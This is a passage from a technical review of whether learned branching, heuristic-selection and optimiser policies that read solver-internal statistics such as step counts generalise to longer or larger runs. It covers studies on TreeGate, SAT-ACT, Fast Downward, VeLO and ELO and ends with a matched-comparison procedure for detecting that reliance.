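Relative features can still change their meaning as a search grows. One of the 61 divides the number of nodes before the first solution by the total so far. After the first solution, the numerator is fixed and the value changes only with the node count. If that solution came after 50 nodes, the value is 0.5 at node 100 and 0.005 at node 10,000. Another feature converts a count x of applied conflict constraints into x/(x + 1), which is 0.99 for a count of 99 and 0.9999 for 9,999. This keeps the feature between 0 and 1, but a policy could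 hardly use it to distinguish a long search from a very long one.

The solver's settings also limit the evidence. In the experiments with TreeGate and TGPPO, the researchers switched off the heuristics that look for good solutions and gave the solver the optimal value in advance. This isolates the effect of branching, but it also means that a large bound gap could only come from a weak bound. In ordinary use, the gap can also be large because the best solution so far is poor, which never happened in these experiments.

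The best weight for a feature may also vary between problems. Scavuzzo and colleagues describe a study by Khalil and colleagues that fitted a separate linear branching rule to each problem during the search. The weights were only weakly correlated between problems, although the product of the pseudocosts was often important. TreeGate might handle this variation by adjusting its gates, but according to the survey, it is unclear how the network uses the tree features to score candidates. Zarpellon and colleagues removed all 61 tree features together, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the disguised step counter from that of, say, the depths of the open nodes.

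The survey also notes that reliability branching still beats these learned policies, perhaps because they spend too much time computing their inputs. Computing time can't be the whole explanation, because reliability branching also needs far fewer nodes. On the test problems of Zarpellon and colleagues, it averages 713 nodes, compared with 2,239 for TreeGate. Some of this advantage comes from by-products of strong branching, such as proofs that a subproblem has no solution. Correcting for these raises its average to 1,277, still 43% lower than TreeGate's.

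None of these studies isolates the effect of longer searches on whether the features help. Gasse and colleagues made searches much longer within each problem class but didn't vary the features. Zarpellon and colleagues did vary them, but on problems with fairly small trees, chosen so that every policy had a good chance of finishing. Training NoTree and TreeGate on small set-covering problems and testing both on large ones would come closer to isolating the effect, although problem size would still change along with search length.

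### How small errors can enlarge the tree

Cheng and Basu (2026), in *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, prove that closely imitating strong branching doesn't guarantee a small tree. One of their examples has n identical blocks of variables. The initial bound exceeds the true optimum by 7 per block, or 7n in total.

Each block contains a key variable. Setting it to 1 lowers the bound by 7n + 1, which is more than the whole excess, so the solver can discard that subproblem at once. Setting it to 0 settles the block. Strong branching always picks a key variable and finishes with 2n + 1 nodes. Setting another variable in the block to either value lowers the bound by only 3, so the solver can discard neither subproblem and the remaining work roughly doubles.

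If a policy departs from strong branching at k of the n decisions that strong branching makes, the tree can have at least

2ᵏ⁺¹ n / 7

nodes. With 1,000 blocks, strong branching needs 2,001 nodes. A policy that agrees with it on 980 of its 1,000 decisions, or 98%, can need more than 299 million.

The number of departures looks small partly because we count them only in situations that strong branching itself reaches. The policy's own tree is far larger and can contain many more. If we count departures in that tree instead, a similar construction makes the tree grow at least in proportion to their number, which is a much weaker effect.

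Another theorem shows that small errors in the scores can make the tree exponentially larger. For any positive ε, there are problems and a policy whose scores are within ε of strong branching's for every candidate at every node of both trees, yet strong branching needs at most 2n + 1 nodes and the policy needs at least 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. For n = 20, that is 41 compared with more than two million. A tiny error can change which of two nearly equal candidates scores higher, and the same wrong choice can then recur throughout the tree. Even with identical scores, a different rule for breaking ties can produce a gap of this size. More training data wouldn't remove the problem, so guarantees based on the number of training samples don't rule it out.

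Cheng and Basu also prove a result that matters for using the bound gap as a feature. In their example, at most one option can be chosen from each group of three, but the relaxation chooses half of each option. Adding a constraint that limits each group's total to 1 closes the gap, and the search ends at the first node. If the limit is 1.01 instead, the constraint still closes 98% of the gap, but with 20 groups every possible branching rule needs at least 2,097,151 nodes. A nearly closed gap can therefore precede either a very short search or an enormous one. Real solvers can avoid the large search in this example because the total must be a whole number, so they can round the bound of 20.2 down to 20.

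Cheng and Basu describe their results as worst cases that don't contradict the success of learned policies on structured problems. The branching theorems hold whatever inputs the policy receives, so a policy that uses only instance features can make the same errors, and the results are not evidence that solver-internal features are harmful. They do show why a slight distortion from an unfamiliar feature value could matter when two candidates are nearly tied, and why agreement with an expert is a poor test of a branching policy. Zarpellon and colleagues also found agreement to be a poor test in practice. On new problems, the NoTree policy with the highest agreement (68.4%) needed 20% more nodes than the one with the lowest (64.0%).

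## What happens in SAT solvers and automated planners?

Learned policies for SAT solvers and planners have mostly kept an advantage on problems larger than those in training, although the advantage sometimes became much smaller. The main studies did not train a matched policy without solver statistics, so the evidence about the effect of those statistics is indirect.

### How a SAT solver searches

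A SAT solver looks for true and false values that satisfy every clause of a formula. The leading solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). They repeatedly pick a variable, give it a value and work out which other values follow. These forced steps are called propagations. Suppose the formula contains the clauses

(¬a ∨ b), (¬a ∨ c), (¬b ∨ ¬c),

where ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". If the solver sets a to true, the first two clauses force b and c to be true, which violates the third. This is a conflict. By combining the three clauses, the solver derives the new clause ¬a, so it never tries a = true again. In larger formulas, a learned clause usually excludes a combination of values and can rule out a large part of the search.

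The solver keeps several statistics as it runs. A variable's activity reflects how often it has recently taken part in conflicts. The VSIDS rule always branches on the available variable with the highest activity. *Learning Heuristics for Quantified Boolean Formulas through Reinforcement Learning* (Lederman, Rabe and colleagues, 2018) describes VSIDS as the dominant rule for over 20 years. To decide which learned clauses to keep, solvers use a clause's length and its literal block distance, the number of separate branching levels its variables come from. They also count conflicts, for example to decide when to restart. A restart erases the current values but normally keeps the learned clauses and the activities.

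Activity can mislead even a hand-written rule, and its usefulness depends on the type of problem. *A Reinforcement Learning based Reset Policy for CDCL SAT Solvers* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2024) reports that two leading solvers did much better on formulas from Bitcoin mining when they periodically replaced all activities with random values. The same change made them worse on formulas from the SAT Competition, an annual contest between solvers.

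One learned policy for SAT solvers decides at each restart whether to randomise the variables' activity scores. It learns from scratch in every run and receives no solver statistics as inputs, so its results can't show whether a policy trained on some runs would work on others. But giving less weight to results from earlier in the run was crucial to its performance, because the search changes as the solver learns and deletes clauses.

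### Branching on larger formulas

Lederman and colleagues trained a branching policy for quantified Boolean formulas, which are statements such as "for every x there is a y that satisfies these clauses". The policy received the formula, labels showing which variables had values and which clauses the solver had learned, and five numbers describing the solver's overall state. Training on small, easy formulas helped it solve much larger and harder ones, but transfer to formulas from other sources was limited, so a change in the type of problem seems to have mattered more than a change in size.

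*SAT-ACT* measures transfer to larger formulas in more detail. Its policy is a neural network that receives the current clauses, including learned ones, as a graph. For each variable, the inputs include whether it has a value, the branching level at which it got that value and how often it occurs. For each clause, they include its length and the shares of its literals that are true, false or undecided. The network also receives the share of variables with values, the current branching level and the numbers of variables and clauses. It does not receive activities, conflict counts or restart counts, the statistics most closely tied to the run's history.

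The training data came from an instrumented version of CaDiCaL, a leading CDCL solver, and 16,000 formulas from each of three artificially generated families. The procedure worked as follows:

1. CaDiCaL solved a formula, and the researchers saved up to six decision points from early in the run, later in the run and after restarts.
2. At each point, they tried up to eight variables with both values. For each of these choices, CaDiCaL continued from the same state until it finished or reached a limit.
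3. They compared the choices in pairs. One choice counted as better if its run finished and the other's didn't, if it needed no more work on any of four measures and less on at least one, or if it led more directly to the answer. They discarded pairs with conflicting or insufficient evidence.
4. The network learned to give the better choice in each remaining pair a higher score. It also learned to copy CaDiCaL's own choice wherever no tested alternative was better.

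The original formulas have 40 to 200 variables, and the "Hard" formulas have 200 to 400 (200 to 300 in the PS family). The table shows how much the same trained networks reduced total work compared with CaDiCaL alone, first on new formulas of the original size and then on the Hard ones. The last column gives the median ratio of propagations with the network to propagations without it, so a value below 1 means the typical formula needed less work with the network.

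| Family | Conflicts | Decisions | Propagations | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SR | −38% / −28% | −35% / −27% | −37% / −28% | 0.58 / 0.68 |
| Community Attachment (CA) | −11% / −4% | −7% / −4% | −9% / −3% | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Popularity-Similarity (PS) | −33% / −4% | −32% / −4% | −31% / −4% | 0.48 / 0.48 |

The network transferred in the sense that it still reduced all three totals in every family. In SR, it kept about three-quarters of its advantage. In PS, the total saving almost disappeared, although the typical formula still needed less than half the propagations. The longest runs contribute most to a total, so the network evidently saved little on the longest PS runs.

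One possible reason is that the network made at most three branching decisions per run, and CaDiCaL's own rules made the rest. Three good decisions may matter less in a very long search. This limit also means that longer runs did not give the network more decisions in which its errors could compound.

The form of the inputs may also have helped. In all three families, the average Hard formula has more clauses than the largest original one (1,616 compared with 1,233 in SR). The network receives the logarithm of this count, which is 7.4 for 1,616 clauses and 7.1 for 1,233, so the values are only slightly above the original range. *SAT-ACT* did not test other forms of the inputs, so this explanation is a guess.

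The network reduces search work on the original formulas but doesn't save time, because CaDiCaL often solves them within milliseconds, while three calls to the network take about 40 to 60 milliseconds. On harder problems, the network can save more time than it uses. A version trained on SAT Competition formulas from 2017 to 2022 helped CaDiCaL solve 773 of the 1,200 formulas from 2023 to 2025, compared with 768 without it. On the 752 formulas that CaDiCaL solved both with and without the network, total running time fell by 10%, including the network's own time.

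### Switching heuristics in a planner

*Learning Heuristic Selection with Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Speck, Biedenkapp and colleagues, 2020) reports the Fast Downward experiment described earlier, in which a policy picks one of four heuristics at every expansion. For each heuristic, the planner keeps an open list of the situations it has found but not yet expanded, sorted by that heuristic's estimate of their distance to the goal. It expands the best situation on the list the policy chooses, then adds the new situations to all the lists, so it keeps the progress made with one heuristic when it switches to another.

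In theory, using the statistics of these lists can reduce the number of expansions exponentially. In an example by Speck and colleagues, the first expansion finds two situations. One is a single step from the goal, and the other leads into a very large dead end. One heuristic ranks the first situation higher, and the other ranks the second higher. A schedule fixed in advance picks a heuristic without using the lists' statistics. If it picks the wrong one, it needs 2ⁿ⁻² expansions, or about 262,000 for n = 20. A rule that always picks the heuristic with the lowest average estimate on its list needs two.

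The trained policy couldn't apply this rule in general, because it received only the changes in the averages, not the averages themselves.

Speck and colleagues trained five policies for each of six planning domains, with 100 training problems and 100 test problems per domain. The table gives the average number of test problems solved within five minutes. Alternation uses the four heuristics in turn.

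| Domain | Learned policy | Alternation | Best single heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | 84.4 | 83.3 | 66 |
| Blocksworld | 92.9 | 83.7 | 92 |
| Childsnack | 88.0 | 86.7 | 86 |
| Rovers | 95.2 | 96.0 | 84 |
| Sokoban | 87.7 | 87.0 | 90 |
| VisitAll | 56.9 | 51.5 | 60 |
| Total | 505.1 | 488.2 | 478 |

The learned policies have the highest total, but much of their lead over alternation comes from Blocksworld. When Speck and colleagues added a fifth heuristic, the lead shrank from 17 problems to 7. Fast Downward's built-in alternation also did slightly better than the learned policies, because it avoids the delay of communicating with an external program.

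The learned policies solved 87.0% of the training problems but 84.2% of the test problems, a drop that Speck and colleagues attribute partly to overfitting. But alternation, which involves no training, also fell, from 83.0% to 81.4%, so the test problems were probably a little harder. That leaves only about 1.2 points of the learned policies' 2.8-point drop that could be due to overfitting.

The policies often succeeded in episodes longer than any they had trained on. Of the test problems they solved, 33% needed more than the 7,500 expansions allowed in training, and the share was higher in Barman (49%) and VisitAll (66%). The policies solved 1 more problem than alternation did in Barman and 5 more in VisitAll. These figures don't show what happened in the runs that failed.

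The policies' behaviour also changed little during a run. In Barman, they chose their most-used heuristic in 56% of expansions in the first quarter of a solved run and in 61% to 62% in each later quarter. The shifts in the other domains were similarly small. In Sokoban, the policies chose the same heuristic 98% of the time, so the statistics can have had little influence there.

The way the inputs were computed probably contributes to this stability. If the planner adds a situation whose estimate is 10 below the average, the average falls by about 0.1 on a list of 100 situations and about 0.001 on a list of 10,000. Many of the inputs are therefore close to zero late in a long run, which keeps them within a familiar range but gives the policy little basis for changing its behaviour.

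Adriaensen and colleagues repeated the training in three of the domains and obtained similar averages. But one of their five Barman policies solved only 67 problems, while the other four solved 84 to 88. The best single heuristic solves 66, so an unlucky training run can remove almost all of the learned policy's advantage.

### When the training is at fault

A policy can also fail on large problems because training didn't work well, whatever its inputs. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, studied a task for which theory provides a good policy. The solver has to find a hidden string of n zeros and ones, and the quality f of a candidate is the number of correct positions. The policy sets λ, which controls how many new candidates the solver creates at each step. As n grows, no policy has a better rate of growth in expected running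 time than

λ = √(n / (n − f)).

With n = 100 and f = 90, λ should be about 3.2. With n = 1,000 and the same f, it should be about 1.05, and it reaches 3.2 only at f = 900. The right λ here depends on the share f/n, so the raw quality f, an internal feature, transfers perfectly across sizes once it is divided by the instance feature n.

Two standard RL methods nevertheless did worse as n increased. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this partly to too little exploration and partly to discounting, the common practice of multiplying a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37% of its value and one 500 steps away for less than 1%, so the later part of a long episode has almost no effect on training.

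Setting γ to 1 solved this problem for DDQN, the method Speck and colleagues used, but PPO's training signal was too noisy. With a further change to encourage exploration, DDQN roughly matched the theoretical policy. Poor results on long episodes can come from the training objective even when the features are suitable.

The choice of training problems matters too. Benjamins, Cenikj and colleagues (2024), in *Instance Selection for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration with Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that common types of problem have too much influence on training and rarer ones too little. They first trained a policy on all the training problems and recorded its actions and rewards on each. From these records they picked a small, varied subset, then trained a new policy on it for the same number of steps.

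Two experiments compared policies trained on a selected subset of problems with policies trained on the full set. In the first, an artificial task, the policy has to follow two S-shaped curves for 10 steps. In the second, it sets the step size of the optimiser CMA-ES on ten mathematical functions, with four versions of each function for training and one for testing. In both, the policies trained on the subset did better on the test problems. All the policies received the same inputs, including the remaining budget, so the improvement came only from the choice of training problems.

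On CMA-ES, the new policies beat policies trained on the individual test problems, which Benjamins and colleagues had intended as an upper limit. They suggest that training on varied problems helps avoid poor solutions that training on a single problem can lead to. The best way to select the subset differed between the two tasks, so the method needs some tuning. They did not test episodes longer than those in training, so it is unknown whether a varied subset would also help a policy that relies on the remaining budget.

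### A learned distance estimate on longer puzzles

*Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (Tuero, Buro and Lelis, 2025) reports a clearer failure on longer problems. In BoulderDash, a puzzle on a 14×14 grid, an agent has to collect a diamond and reach the exit. The training puzzles required one key to reach the diamond. A further test required two keys to open two doors in a row, which made solutions about a third longer.

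Weighted A* expands the situation with the lowest value of g + 1.5h, where g is the cost so far and h is a neural network's estimate of the remaining cost. LevinTS instead uses a learned policy and expands the situation with the lowest (d + 1)/π, where d is the number of steps so far and π is the probability the policy assigns to that sequence of steps. PHS* combines a learned policy with a learned cost estimate. Tuero and colleagues also tested versions of LevinTS and PHS* whose policies use learned intermediate goals.

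| Method | One key: solved | One key: expansions | Two keys: solved | Two keys: expansions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted A* | 100 | 1,194 | 73 | 9,713 |
| LevinTS | 100 | 61 | 100 | 131 |
| PHS* | 100 | 54 | 100 | 72 |
| LevinTS with subgoals | 100 | 65 | 100 | 72 |
| PHS* with subgoals | 100 | 53 | 100 | 71 |

The expansion counts are averages over solved puzzles, so the figure for weighted A* excludes the 27 it didn't solve. Tuero and colleagues suggest that it may have failed on these because its cost estimate was trained on a smaller range of distances.

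An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose the network never gives an estimate above 50. At the start of a puzzle that needs 70 steps, g + 1.5h is 0 + 1.5 × 50 = 75. After ten correct steps the estimate is still 50, so the value has risen to 85, and the search goes back to alternatives near the start. With correct estimates, the value would have fallen from 105 to 100, and the search would have continued forwards.

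The results of PHS* suggest that the learned estimate was still of some use on the longer puzzles. PHS* also relies on such an estimate, yet it solved all of them, and without subgoals it needed fewer expansions than LevinTS. A strong policy may make errors in the estimate less important. If the policy gives a wrong step a probability of 1% and the right one 99%, LevinTS ranks the wrong step 99 times worse, and PHS* applies a similar penalty. Weighted A* has no such protection against errors in the estimate. It was also by far the least efficient method on the original puzzles, so the range of distances may not be the only reason it failed.

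Unlike a raw solver counter, a learned estimate can be wrong on an unfamiliar problem and still look normal, as the constant 50 does in the example. A step count of 5,000 is correct even if it is unfamiliar to the policy. The estimates in Fast Downward's open lists can also be inaccurate, but they come from hand-written formulas and so have no training range to leave. The BoulderDash result is therefore direct evidence that a learned estimate can fail on longer problems, but only indirect evidence about policies that read a solver's counters.

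## What happens when a learned optimiser runs longer than in training?

A learned optimiser often works well for a while, then stalls, becomes unstable or ends with a worse result than a shorter run would have given. Training it on longer runs helps. The effect of length is easier to study here than in branch and bound or planning, where longer searches usually come from larger problems. A researcher can train the same neural network on the same data for 100,000 steps instead of 20,000.

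### How a learned optimiser works

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters to reduce a loss, a number that measures its errors. At each step the optimiser receives the gradient, which shows how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The simplest hand-designed rule is

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − α gₙ,

where w is a parameter, g is its gradient and α is the learning rate. Adam and its variant AdamW also use running averages of past gradients.

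A learned optimiser replaces the rule with a small neural network. Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, describe a standard design called small_fc. For each parameter, it computes a direction d and a magnitude m, and the update is

wₙ₊₁ = wₙ − 0.001 d exp(0.001 m).

The network has 39 inputs.

| Inputs | Number | Kind |
|---|---|---|
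| Current gradient and parameter value | 2 | Current state of the run |
| Running averages of gradients and their squares, and quantities derived from them | 26 | Accumulated history |
| Step count on eleven different scales | 11 | Progress counter |

All 39 features depend on the state of the run, so they are all solver-internal. An optimiser without any of them would have no inputs, so the useful question is which kinds still work in a longer run.

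The step inputs have the form tanh(n/τ − 1), where n is the step count and τ takes eleven values from 1 to 100,000. The tanh function keeps them between −1 and 1, but they can still leave the range they covered in training. If training runs last at most 2,000 steps, the input with τ = 10,000 only moves from −0.76 to −0.66 in training, but it is almost 1 by step 50,000. The input with τ = 100,000 is practically constant in training, so training hardly constrains how the network responds when this input reaches −0.46 at step 50,000. Five of the eleven inputs are clearly outside their training range at that step.

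Researchers train the optimiser by letting it train many small models and adjusting its weights so that those models end up with lower losses. This is called meta-training. Each model's training run is one episode. The runs are usually short, partly because a single adjustment to the optimiser's weights can require thousands of steps.

### Early attempts at longer runs

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* that long runs also make meta-training numerically difficult. Calculating how an early update affects the final loss requires multiplying together a factor for every later step. If each factor were 1.01, the product would be 2.7 after 100 steps and about 10⁴³ after 10,000. Splitting the run into short pieces avoids these huge numbers but introduces a bias. When the researchers used short pieces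 to tune Adam's learning rate, the rate started close to its best value and moved away from it.

In *Learned Optimizers that Scale and Generalize*, Wichrowska, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2017) tried to prepare an optimiser for long runs, after finding that an earlier design didn't cope with them. They drew the length of each training run from a long-tailed distribution. Each run had 1 segment plus a random number averaging 50, and each segment had 50 steps plus a random number averaging 200. The average run therefore lasted 51 × 250 = 12,750 steps, and some were much longer.

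Their optimiser received running averages of the gradient, divided by their typical recent size, but no step count. Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 would therefore leave these inputs unchanged. The optimiser output relative changes to the learning rate instead of the rate itself. Each training run began with a random learning rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻², which kept the optimiser from memorising a fixed schedule.

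Meta-training used small artificial problems and no neural networks. The optimiser still trained two large image classifiers, Inception V3 and ResNet V2, about as well as tuned hand-designed optimisers for the first 10,000 to 20,000 steps, but then stopped making effective progress. It had no step counter, so an optimiser can apparently fail late in a run without one. However, the length of the run may not have been the cause, because the classifiers were also vastly larger than the training problems.

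The optimiser may have learned little about late steps during training, because it often solved the training problems almost exactly early in a run. Wichrowska and colleagues later added random noise to the parameters at every step to keep the rest of the run informative. The Inception V3 test included this change, but the optimiser still stalled.

Metz and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of individual inputs more directly. They trained an optimiser on runs that gradually lengthened to 10,000 steps, giving it the gradient, the parameter value, running averages of the gradient and the step number. They then retrained it without some of these inputs. It did nearly as well without the step number but failed to converge without the running averages.

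In these matched comparisons at the training length, the learned optimiser needed the accumulated history but did almost as well without the progress counter. A designer worried about longer runs could therefore have left out the counter, although the comparisons don't show whether this would have helped in those runs.

### VeLO beyond 20,000 steps

The most detailed tests of long runs concern VeLO, a learned optimiser that Metz, Harrison and colleagues (*VeLO*, 2022) trained with about 4,000 TPU-months of computing (TPUs are Google's machine-learning chips). For each block of parameters, such as the weights of one layer, VeLO uses a recurrent network that keeps a memory from step to step and sets the weights of a tiny second network. The tiny network then updates the individual parameters in the block.

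The recurrent network receives gradient statistics, measures of whether the loss is falling and nine progress inputs of the form

tanh(10 (t/T − s)),

where t is the current step, T is the planned length of the run and s takes values from 0.03 to 1.1. VeLO makes visible use of them. Whether a run lasts 1,000 or 10,000 steps, the loss drops sharply just before the planned end. In runs of 10,000 steps on 83 test problems, VeLO beat Adam with a tuned learning rate on every one.

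For most of VeLO's meta-training, runs lasted between 200 and 20,000 steps. Metz and colleagues tested this version in runs of up to 100,000 steps. It did well on some tasks, but on others, including a small image classifier and two small language models, the loss rose and fell in ways that suggested instability.

The nine progress inputs can't explain this by leaving their training range, because t/T goes from 0 to 1 in every run, whatever its length. But the recurrent network's memory had to carry information through five times as many steps, and small errors had longer to build up. Because the counter is divided by its limit, the same value of t/T also stood for a different number of completed steps than in training.

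One remedy was to add up the gradients from ten steps and apply VeLO once. This turned 100,000 steps into 10,000 updates, well within the training range, and the runs became more stable and reached lower losses. Fewer updates, less gradient noise, or both could explain the improvement. Each gradient comes from a small random batch of data, and averaging ten batches cuts the variance of the noise to a tenth.

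| | One batch per update | Ten batches per update |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 updates | Within the training range | The remedy: more stable |
| 100,000 updates | Unstable on some tasks | Not reported |

The missing case, 100,000 updates with ten batches per update, would separate the two explanations. If VeLO were still unstable, noise could not be the main cause. This test would need ten times as much data as the original run. Other results confirm that batch size affects VeLO's performance. With batches eight times the normal size, it beat tuned Adam on five of six larger benchmark tasks, but at 32 times the normal size both optimisers performed poorly.

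The other remedy was to continue VeLO's meta-training on runs of up to 200,000 steps. This removed the instability in the image classifier and greatly improved the results on both language models. The improvement is better evidence that the length of the training runs matters, because the gradient noise in the test runs stayed the same. It isn't conclusive, since Metz and colleagues also moved to larger training problems in this phase, and more meta-training might have helped even without longer runs.

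The improved version still got worse as runs approached and passed 200,000 steps. In one task, VeLO trained a network to predict the energies of crystals. A 46,000-step run with VeLO beat a 184,000-step run with tuned Adam, and VeLO remained far more effective than Adam in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, its results got worse even in absolute terms.

Few of VeLO's training runs reached this range. Run lengths were drawn from a log-uniform distribution, so a run was equally likely to last 200–2,000, 2,000–20,000 or 20,000–200,000 steps, and only about 4% would last more than 150,000. The crystal task also used a type of network that never appeared in VeLO's training, so length may not be the only reason for the decline.

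### Running past the planned end

Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the progress inputs. Researchers often extend training after a run has finished, and VeLO then needs a new value for the planned length. Metz and colleagues compared four ways to continue training on 620 tasks. Each task had 20,000 steps, split into two runs at a random point, on average halfway through.

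The third column of this table shows the progress ratio t/T during the second run if the first lasted 8,000 steps and the second lasts 12,000.

| Method | VeLO's running averages and memory | Progress ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue unchanged | Kept | 1 to 2.5 | Worst in 52% of tasks |
| Reset everything | Cleared | 0 to 1 | Second worst overall |
| Reset only the step count and planned length | Kept | 0 to 1 | Best of the four in 25% |
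| Raise the planned length to 20,000 | Kept | 0.4 to 1 | Best of the four in 49% |

The first and last methods start with the same model, running averages and memory. They differ mainly in the planned length, which determines the progress inputs. In training, the input with s = 1.1 never rises above −0.76, but it soon approaches 1 if VeLO continues unchanged. In the runs that Metz and colleagues examined individually, the loss then tended to rise slowly.

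This is direct evidence that an unfamiliar progress value can harm an optimiser that relies on it, even when the total number of steps is well within its training range. The planned length also affects the time spans over which VeLO averages the loss, so the progress value may not explain all of the harm. Correcting the planned length removed most of the damage, and a single uninterrupted run beat the corrected method on only 54% of tasks.

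VeLO uses its progress inputs to anticipate the planned end of a run and lower the loss just before it, so the experiment doesn't show that VeLO would be better without them.

### Moving training effort to later steps

In July 2026, Huang and colleagues proposed Efficient Long-hOrizon learning (ELO), a way to train for long runs with less compute. They point out that standard meta-training spends too much compute on early steps, because every run begins with a new, untrained model. If run lengths follow a log-uniform distribution from 100 to 2,000 steps, every run includes the first 100 steps but only 23% reach step 1,000. Training therefore keeps repeating the early steps, which the optimiser already handles well, and rarely covers the later steps where it fails.

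ELO changes the procedure as follows:

1. With a probability of 80%, a training run starts from a saved point in an earlier run. Otherwise it starts from a new model.
2. At each step, the learned optimiser and a hand-designed expert both propose an update, and the model receives a weighted average. The expert's weight falls from 100% to zero over the course of meta-training.
3. The learned optimiser initially aims to match the expert's updates, then increasingly aims for a low loss.
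4. The point with the lowest loss in the run replaces the saved one, so the next resumed run starts just before the loss levelled off or began to rise.

Each run remains short, but a chain of runs can reach much later steps. The latest step reached in training rose from 5,153 to 91,221 when the resume probability increased from 10% to 90%.

Huang and colleagues applied ELO to small_fc and to Celo2, a newer learned optimiser that processes weights as whole matrices. They used only tiny image classifiers for meta-training, then tested by training two large classifiers for 50,000 steps on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The table gives the large classifiers' accuracy on new images, averaged over three runs.

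| Optimiser | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| small_fc | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| small_fc with gradually longer runs and imitation | 71.9% | 67.7% |
| small_fc with ELO | 74.1% | 75.2% |
| Celo2 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| AdamW | 75.8% | 74.0% |

The gain was very large for small_fc on ViT-B/16 and modest for Celo2, which already did well. The paper describes the ELO-trained optimisers as better than AdamW on image classification, but small_fc trained with ELO did worse than AdamW on ResNet-50.

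On language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, Celo2 with ELO reached a lower loss than AdamW and Muon, a strong hand-designed optimiser. The researchers had used the 124-million-parameter task to choose the resume probability, so the result on that task may slightly overstate how well the method works. With 1.3 billion parameters, Muon was best, though Celo2 with ELO still did much better than ordinary Celo2.

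ELO increased meta-training time by 36% for small_fc, from 3 hours 14 minutes to 4 hours 23 minutes on one H100 GPU. For Celo2, the increase was 24%, to 6 hours 25 minutes. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the extra time to moving data, and expect the percentage increase to be smaller when the training tasks are larger.

An ablation on the smallest language model shows why ELO needs the expert. Restarting from saved points without an expert made meta-training unstable, because the optimiser was trained on difficult late steps before it had learned reliable updates. The expert alone improved results greatly, and adding the restarts improved them further. The gain from restarts grew later in the run, which is consistent with their mainly teaching the optimiser to handle late steps.

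Most of small_fc's step inputs should also have stayed closer to their training range, since its training now included much later steps. But the expert helped a great deal without extending the runs, so unfamiliar step counts can't have been the whole problem. Huang and colleagues didn't train a version without step inputs. In the tests, all the optimisers used a hand-designed schedule that adjusted the learning rate to the planned length, so the end of the run didn't depend on the learned networks alone.

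### Larger problems in a conic solver

Oshin and colleagues trained a policy that adjusts the settings of the numerical optimiser COSMO, using the current candidate solution and its residuals, or remaining errors. This policy was tested differently, on larger problems but mostly with runs no longer than those in training.

The tests covered three types of problem. Max cut divides the nodes of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The robust Kalman filter reconstructs an object's path from measurements with large errors. Robust control plans a machine's movements to allow for disturbances. The table shows the median number of iterations for COSMO's usual adaptive rule and for the learned policy, with the typical speed-up on individual problems in brackets.

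| Problem | Training size | 5 times larger | 10 times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max cut | 216 / 86 (2.5×) | 432 / 204 (2.1×) | 593 / 316 (1.9×) |
| Robust Kalman filter | 318 / 25 (12.5×) | 320 / 48 (6.7×) | 320 / 66 (4.8×) |
| Robust control | 66 / 16 (4.2×) | 46 / 14 (3.3×) | 43 / 14 (2.6×) |

Both methods solved all 20 problems of each type and size. The learned policy's advantage shrank in all three rows, but for different reasons. In robust control, the policy was as fast as before and the usual rule improved. With the Kalman filter, the usual rule needed the same number of iterations at every size, while the policy needed more than twice as many as before. Oshin and colleagues attribute this to the shift away from the training distribution. Training runs for this problem had lasted 100 iterations, so 66 iterations was still within the length seen in training.

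Both methods needed more iterations on larger max-cut problems, and the policy's count grew somewhat faster. On these problems, the settings diverged when COSMO adopted the policy's proposals at every iteration. Oshin and colleagues therefore let the policy change a setting only if the new value differed from the old one by more than a factor of five. The usual rule had the same restriction.

They suspect the typical size of the residuals changed with problem size. Even if residuals always end near zero, their earlier values can differ from those the policy saw in training. The policy receives some residuals divided by the size of the quantities involved and others unscaled, which may have left it exposed to this change.

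Letting the policy act less often restored stability in COSMO, as it did in VeLO. COSMO's updates contain no random gradient noise, so averaging out such noise can't explain the improvement. This makes it more plausible that fewer updates also helped VeLO, although the two systems are too different for the comparison to prove it.

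## How can reliance on solver-internal features be detected?

The most reliable way to detect this reliance is to train the policy with and without the features, then compare the two versions on episodes longer or harder than those in training. Tests on a single finished policy take less compute, but they mainly show whether the policy uses a feature. A policy can be right to depend heavily on a feature, so showing harm requires further evidence.

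### The matched comparison

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose which features to test, and treat closely related ones as a group. A policy that loses its step count but keeps the number of nodes explored can still work out how long the run has lasted.
2. Train one version with the group and one without it, on the same problems and with the same budget for training and tuning. To keep the networks the same size, the version without the features can receive constant zeros in their place throughout training.
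3. Repeat the training of both versions with several random seeds.
4. Test all the policies on a grid of conditions that varies length and difficulty separately.
5. Calculate how the advantage of the features changes between training conditions and each test condition.

For step 4, a researcher can run a learned optimiser for more steps on the same task. For a tree search, they can run a fixed reference rule on each test problem and record how many steps it needs and how much progress it makes per step. Problems with similar progress per step but different step counts approximate a pure length shift.

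For step 5, let S₁(c) be the score with the features under condition c and S₀(c) the score without them. The advantage is

A(c) = S₁(c) − S₀(c),

and the change in advantage is

Δ(c) = A(c) − A(training).

The success rates in this table are invented.

| Test condition | With features | Without features | Advantage | Change in advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 90% | 84% | +6 | – |
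| Longer | 55% | 68% | −13 | −19 |
| Harder | 71% | 66% | +5 | −1 |
| Longer and harder | 38% | 50% | −12 | −18 |

A negative change means the features have become less useful, and a negative advantage means they do harm. Here, the features do harm on longer episodes but still help on harder episodes of the original length. Testing only the last condition would have left the cause unclear.

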